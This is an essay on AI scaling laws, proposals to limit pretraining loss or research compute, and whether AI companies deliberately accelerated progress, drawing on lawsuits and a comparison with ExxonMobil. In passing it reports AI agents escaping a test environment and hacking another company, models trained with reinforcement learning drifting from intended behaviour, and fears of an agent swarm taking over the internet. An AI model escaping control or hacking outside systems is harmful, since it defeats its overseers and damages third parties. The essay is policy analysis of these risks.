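Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is harder to answer with better auditing. If a limit applied only to pretraining, GPT-4.5 would reach it before o3, which has a higher loss but scores higher on capability. Companies would then put more effort into reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks this could be the more dangerous path, because models would be more likely to stop doing what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with automatic rewards) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

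OpenAI's history supports him. Its models' loss stayed nearly flat for almost three years, much as it would have under a limit, yet the models kept improving. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of the gain to reasoning and other later stages of training. Reinforcement learning was cheap to scale up then, so a limit introduced today might slow progress more. But those three years are evidence that a loss limit would not freeze capability.

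Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Those systems could probably then build still more capable ones without crossing the limit. Larsen and colleagues therefore consider the proposal incomplete, but not harmful, because developers could add other restrictions once they had agreed on one. Besides loss, Kaplan would have developers track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

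### What builds up behind a limit

While a limit is in force, researchers can keep finding better methods that nobody is allowed to use in a large pretraining run. These unused methods, or unused compute, are called an overhang. If a company broke the limit, or everyone agreed to lift it, loss could fall very quickly. Someone might also steal the methods and use them elsewhere.

Suppose a limit lasts two years, during which compute grows fivefold a year and better methods cut the amount of compute needed by two-thirds each year. When it ends, a developer could train with the equivalent of 225 times as much compute as at the start. Under the 2020 exponent, its loss would drop by about 24% in one step, though a floor on the loss would make the drop smaller. OpenAI may already have gone through something like this by accident, if its rapid progress in 2026 came from a backlog of delayed pretraining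 improvements.

Larsen and colleagues answer that an overhang is harmful only if the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit of the delay. Developers could also lift a limit gradually, or keep it. Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing down creates some overhang, and that this one creates a little less than a limit on overall capability would, because reinforcement learning could continue. They would still prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well.

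Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks that limiting what a model can do is the wrong approach and would rather cap the compute that companies use for research. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume development, which is a problem for any limit that depends on a milestone.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe such a cap. Companies could use only a small share of their compute to make models more capable, and most of the rest would go to serving customers or safety research. Companies would report how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the reports. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

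The Whitfill model gives a similar figure. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts the share of its compute used for capability research from 64% to 15%, which leaves less than a quarter of the original research compute. If research compute then kept growing a little over threefold a year, it would return to its earlier level in about 1.2 years. A one-time cut therefore delays progress by about that long, after which progress continues at the old pace. To slow it lastingly, developers would have to keep lowering the share or buy fewer chips.

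### Whether the trend is inevitable

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a limit on loss, and Anthropic's chief scientist has replied with a list of improvements. Both treat the pace as something companies can choose, at least together, because a limit would make no sense if loss were going to fall on schedule whatever developers did. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also calls for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he thinks a complete stop is infeasible.

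A limit might still not hold, because each company could use its own scaling law to estimate what it would gain by breaking the agreement, and would know that its rivals could do the same. The proposal is evidence that the people closest to the trend don't regard it as a law of nature, but they may be overestimating their ability to cooperate.

A voluntary limit would also get harder to maintain. If methods kept cutting the compute needed to a third of the previous year's level, and those methods became public, a model that cost $500 million in computing at the start would cost about $19 million after three years, even if chips got no cheaper. Many more organisations could then afford to exceed the limit, including some that had never agreed to it.

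## Whether following the recipe shows deliberate acceleration

If AI companies can agree to slow down, as Pachocki and Amodei now propose, critics can ask whether the same companies chose the speed of the past several years. The case that they did has four premises:

1. Developers knew that more training compute would produce more capable systems.
2. They believed that sufficiently capable systems could be dangerous.
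3. They could have gone more slowly.
4. They increased compute quickly anyway.

Developers accelerated AI deliberately if they knew what more compute would do, had a slower option and added the compute anyway. Saying so is an accusation because they believed AI was dangerous. Vaccine makers also deliberately sped up their work during the Covid pandemic, but most people were grateful.

### What a critic would have to prove

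To prove what developers knew, a critic needs evidence from before they made their decisions. From January 2020, OpenAI had a formula for how far loss would fall with more compute, but it had no formula for how abilities would change. Still, nobody spends $100 million on a training run expecting the same abilities as before, and knowing something in the ordinary sense doesn't require certainty. Later statements are weaker evidence. Amodei described a "smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" in a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, but he was looking back at the trend, so the passage doesn't show what he expected in 2020.

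A scaling law contains no information about harm, so evidence that developers expected danger has to come from their own warnings. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But GPT-3 was far from superhuman, so a critic who alleges deliberate acceleration also has to show that building harmless models brought dangerous ones closer.

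The blogger Scott Alexander argued this in early 2023 in his Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. Forecasters on Metaculus had recently expected superintelligence around 2043, but after a run of impressive models they moved the date to 2031. Alexander suspected they had overreacted, but if they were right, researchers had eight years instead of twenty to learn how to control such systems, even though the chatbots themselves had done little damage.

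Whether developers could have gone more slowly is a different question for one company than for all of them. American competition law leaves a company largely free to slow down alone because, as Lawfare explains, the key element of an antitrust case is an agreement. Companies have sometimes done so. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after Florida asked a court to restrict its work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days. It is much harder to show that a company could have held back alone for years and stayed in business.

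Developers increased compute, but whether this was acceleration depends on what would have happened otherwise. If today's level of compute arrived about a year earlier because developers acted on the scaling laws, they are responsible for that speedup, not for all the progress since 2020.

### Aiming at speed, foreseeing it and being pushed

A company aims to speed up AI progress if it would count slow progress as a failure. If it wants something else, such as profit or first place, and knows that faster progress will follow, it merely foresees the acceleration. For example, a company that would be just as happy to lead a slow industry as a fast one aims for the lead and accepts the acceleration as a side effect.

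Describing Anthropic's position, Amodei says that a leading company can do more to pull its rivals towards safer practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Altman's argument to investors that spending should keep rising exponentially looks more like deliberate acceleration. In a suit filed in June 2026, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs accuses OpenAI of an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". Even if that is true, a company can want to win without wanting the whole field to go faster.

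Rivals can also push a company to go faster than it would like. According to Willison, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki and Amodei, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. They also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, a phrase that a later lawsuit quoted.

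Pressure affects how much we blame someone, but it doesn't make their action an accident. Aristotle's example was a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. He chooses to do it, though he never would in calm weather, and we don't blame him. We might if he had sailed into a storm he knew was coming.

Scott Alexander makes a similar complaint about OpenAI on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In the early 2010s, people who worried about AI mainly wanted to avoid a race, and hoped that DeepMind, the first big AI company, would go slowly. Alexander says the founding of OpenAI in 2015 ended that hope. If he is right, competitive pressure is a weaker excuse for OpenAI's early years, when it had fewer rivals and was helping to create that pressure. OpenAI did not create all of it, since Microsoft was already afraid of Google's lead in 2019.

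### The comparison with ExxonMobil

Alexander imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists asked as soon as climate change became a real threat, while it kept selling oil. Shortly before he wrote, researchers had documented what the real company knew about climate change.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) searched 32 internal company documents and 72 scientific papers by ExxonMobil scientists. They found 16 projections of future temperature, dating from 1977 to 2003, and compared them with the warming that followed. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Between 63% and 83% of the projections met this test. On average, the company's scientists had expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic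 and government scientists.

A projection can also fail because its author misjudged future emissions and not the climate. Supran and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which compared warming with "forcing", the extra energy trapped by greenhouse gases. They calculated the forcing from carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre, as

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(new concentration / old concentration)

A rise in carbon dioxide from 340 to 410 ppm gives a forcing of about 1.0. If the temperature rose by 0.5°C over the same period, then doubling carbon dioxide, which gives a forcing of 3.7, would warm the planet by about 1.85°C. This test separates the climate's response from the amount people emit, much as a scaling law separates loss from the amount of compute people buy.

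The company's scientists also correctly dismissed the idea of a coming ice age and predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000. Supran and colleagues write that in public, ExxonMobil exaggerated the uncertainties, disparaged climate models and pretended not to know when warming would be measurable.

Like ExxonMobil, AI developers made good quantitative forecasts and then expanded the activity whose effects they had forecast. But ExxonMobil's scientists predicted warming, which is close to the harm itself. AI developers predicted loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, and had only their judgement to rely on when assessing harm.

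Openness is the larger difference. OpenAI's researchers published their scaling law in 2020, and the heads of several AI companies have publicly warned of catastrophe. This openness makes it hard to accuse them of hiding the danger, but it also strengthens the case that they knew about it.

The contrast with ExxonMobil isn't perfect, because five of the 12 documents that contained its projections were peer-reviewed papers that anyone could read, although few of its customers would have. OpenAI also kept its loss figures private until November 2026. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others signed an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks, the consumer group Public Citizen accused them, in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, of fighting to weaken or block safeguards at the same time. If so, the companies are telling the public the truth about the danger while opposing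 measures to reduce it.

Alexander also quotes the writer Brian Chau's cynical view that the warnings are marketing. On this view, a company that calls itself exciting sounds boastful, but one that says its products might take over the world sounds both modest and exciting. If the warnings were only marketing, they would be poor evidence that developers believed in the danger. But OpenAI's leaders were warning about AI before the company had anything to sell, so marketing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

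### The lawsuit of November 2026

Four nonprofits have taken the argument from knowledge and choice to court. On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

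The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including developing superintelligence, letting AI systems improve themselves, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. No court had ruled on these claims by mid-November.

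Much of the nonprofits' case comes from the companies' own leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 warning, Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", SpaceX head Elon Musk's comparison of building AI to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," the nonprofits write, and they add that independent experts support the warnings.

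These statements differ a good deal as evidence. Altman also said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime, which sounds at least partly like a joke. Musk's remark dates from 2014, before he had an AI company. Amodei was estimating the risk from AI in general, not from Anthropic's models. Anthropic's share prospectus is perhaps better evidence, because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors. In it, the company warns that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover. But lawyers put risks in a prospectus partly to protect the company, so the warning doesn't show how likely managers think such an incident is.

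The leaders' statements can support the premise that developers believed in the danger, but they don't show that a particular model is unsafe or that the companies had a slower option. To show actual harm, the nonprofits rely on incidents, such as one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The nonprofits allege that OpenAI took days to notice.

In September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI company and Google for the opposite reason, accusing them of agreeing to slow down. The subscribers don't object to each company slowing on its own, but they say a joint slowdown would break antitrust law and give customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

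### No single company controls the trend

Developers can reply that the trend would continue without any one of them. The same is true of coal companies, but few people think it excuses them, because each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the warming regardless of what others emit. The reply is somewhat better for AI, because the second company to build a model of a given ability adds less danger than the first, especially if the first has already released its model widely.

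This helps followers more than leaders. If the leading company stopped and its rivals kept their pace, the most advanced models would be delayed by the length of its lead. The delay could be longer if the rivals had been copying the leader or hurrying to catch it. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". "Nearly" implies a delay, though perhaps only of months. Alexander noted in 2023 that several companies had matched OpenAI's language models within a few months.

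A company that stopped alone would therefore have caused little delay. The five companies in the November suit could have caused a much longer one by stopping together, so this reply doesn't excuse them as a group.

### Stopping alone gives the lead to others

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by acting selfishly but all would do better if they all cooperated. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one company.

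| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company goes slowly | 3 | 0 |
| Company goes fast | 4 | 1 |

The company does better by going fast, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so each gets a payoff of 1, when both could have had 3 by going slowly.

The table assumes, however, that the company would most like to race ahead while its rival holds back. If it fears that a fast race could end in catastrophe, even for the winner, racing ahead alone might be worth only 2. Going slowly is then the better choice as long as the rival does the same, and the problem is whether each company can trust the other to do so. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* seem to see it this way. Fortune (2026) reports that they want a way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

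So the more seriously a company takes its own warnings, the less it can blame competitive incentives for its decision to race. It can still blame a lack of trust between companies, but then it should welcome rules that bind them all. A company that lobbies against such rules has made it harder for itself to leave the race.

Fear of antitrust law is an obstacle to an agreement. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this fear might deter companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation would clearly help. The September suit suggests that his concern was justified.

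Developers also point to China. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules, and says they have a substantial lead in compute. If so, American companies had room to slow down. Amodei himself wrote in January that export controls on chips could give democracies a buffer to "spend" on building AI more carefully. A small lead would make the argument from China stronger, but it still would not explain why American companies need to race one another.

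### Steady progress might prevent a sudden jump

OpenAI argued in 2023 that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one", because people can learn from each model before a stronger one arrives. Alexander objected that this argument supports releasing a model, waiting until society has adapted, and only then releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot the following February, and was about to announce GPT-4.

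He then tried to construct better versions of the argument. In one, a careful company builds a lead now and uses it later, when models are dangerous enough to be worth studying. Another is about overhang. If researchers find the best methods early, later progress will depend on buying more chips, which is slow and hard to hide. If they don't, an AI system might find those methods itself and improve very suddenly.

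Alexander doubted both, because nobody had managed to keep a long lead and the plan works only if companies turn cautious just when their models become most valuable. The overhang argument also supports research on methods better than it supports spending on compute. Developers did the research and bought the compute at the same time, which left less unused hardware for a later jump in capability but also meant they reached each level of capability sooner.

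A third version has held up better. Alexander suggested that rapid progress might produce an early "fire alarm", a frightening but limited incident that persuades people to act while there is still time. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was something like that, and it did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the escape as one of two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The other is that AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors.

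But the alarm may have come late. Alexander hoped for five years of warning but feared there might be only five months. Amodei worries that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

### Predictability and benefits

Developers can also argue that scaling laws make AI safer, because a company that can predict its next model's loss can prepare for that model. This is partly true, and a limit on loss would depend on such predictions. But nobody can yet translate loss into a list of dangerous abilities, and predicting GPT-4's loss accurately did not help OpenAI notice its escaped agents. Predictability also makes it harder for developers to claim they were surprised. Those who use this defence should be able to show they used their forecasts to schedule safety work as well as to order chips.

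The appeal to benefits, by contrast, justifies acceleration rather than denying it. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For people in that position, a year's delay would be a real loss.

Whether speed is worth the risk depends on how much a delay would reduce that risk. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of ending in a disaster worth nothing, and waiting a year would reduce the value of a good outcome by 1%. The delay would then break even if it raised the chance of a good outcome from 75% to about 75.8%, since 0.758 × 0.99 ≈ 0.75. If the delay reduced the value by 5%, perhaps because we care most about people who are ill now, the chance would have to rise to about 79%.

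Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could "greatly reduce" the risk. If he is right, the benefits of AI are a reason to slow down, because a disaster would destroy them.

### Amodei's change of position and Karpf's reply

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". In September he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

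This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because he already favoured a slight moderation in January and still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in November. But his November essay states the premise about choice more clearly than most critics do. He writes that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ...", as well as on the societies that govern it, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with fixed odds.

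Amodei does not think this counts against his earlier conduct. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones, much as experiments on bacteria would teach little about human psychology. But researchers told Alexander at the time that existing models gave them more than enough to do. Even if Amodei is right about the research, governments could have used the time to write laws, and companies could have improved their security.

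Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, thinks Amodei is sincere but should not be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

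Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators. If the evaluators earn much less than the engineers beside them, Karpf expects many to apply for jobs at the company. If AI investors pay them as much as the engineers earn, they depend on the industry they are checking. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

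Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in November he outlined legislation that includes audits and speed limits. But Karpf's narrower complaint is still valid, that the proposed rules look a lot like what Anthropic already does and so would cost its rivals more.

### Inevitability as a self-fulfilling claim

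In January Amodei also wrote that the creation of powerful AI "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". He argued that someone was bound to find the formula because it is so simple. That may be true, but it doesn't show that someone was bound to find it by 2026, and the date matters a great deal to people trying to make AI safe.

The nonprofits object in their complaint that no other industry may treat unsafe products "as inevitable". Karpf goes further, saying that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. That is too strong, since the scaling laws are public and nobody can undo that, but companies and governments still influence how fast people act on them.

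Believing that the race is inevitable can help keep it going. In the version of the game in which a company fears a fast race, racing ahead alone is worth 2. If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability q, going slowly is worth 3q on average, and going fast is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Going slowly is better only if q is above one half.

If both companies put q at 30%, both go fast, and if both put it at 70%, both slow down. Either way, their expectations prove correct. In the original version, where racing ahead alone is worth 4, going fast is better whatever the other company does, so beliefs make no difference. The claim that acceleration is inevitable can therefore be self-fulfilling only among companies that would prefer to slow down together, as many of their leaders now say they would.

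Expectations can change quickly. According to Huamani, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded in agreement on 12 September, the day Amodei published his call to slow down. But agreeing in public is easy, and a company that doubts its rivals' promises will still put q below one half. A law with real penalties could raise q even if the companies don't trust one another, but only for the companies it covers.
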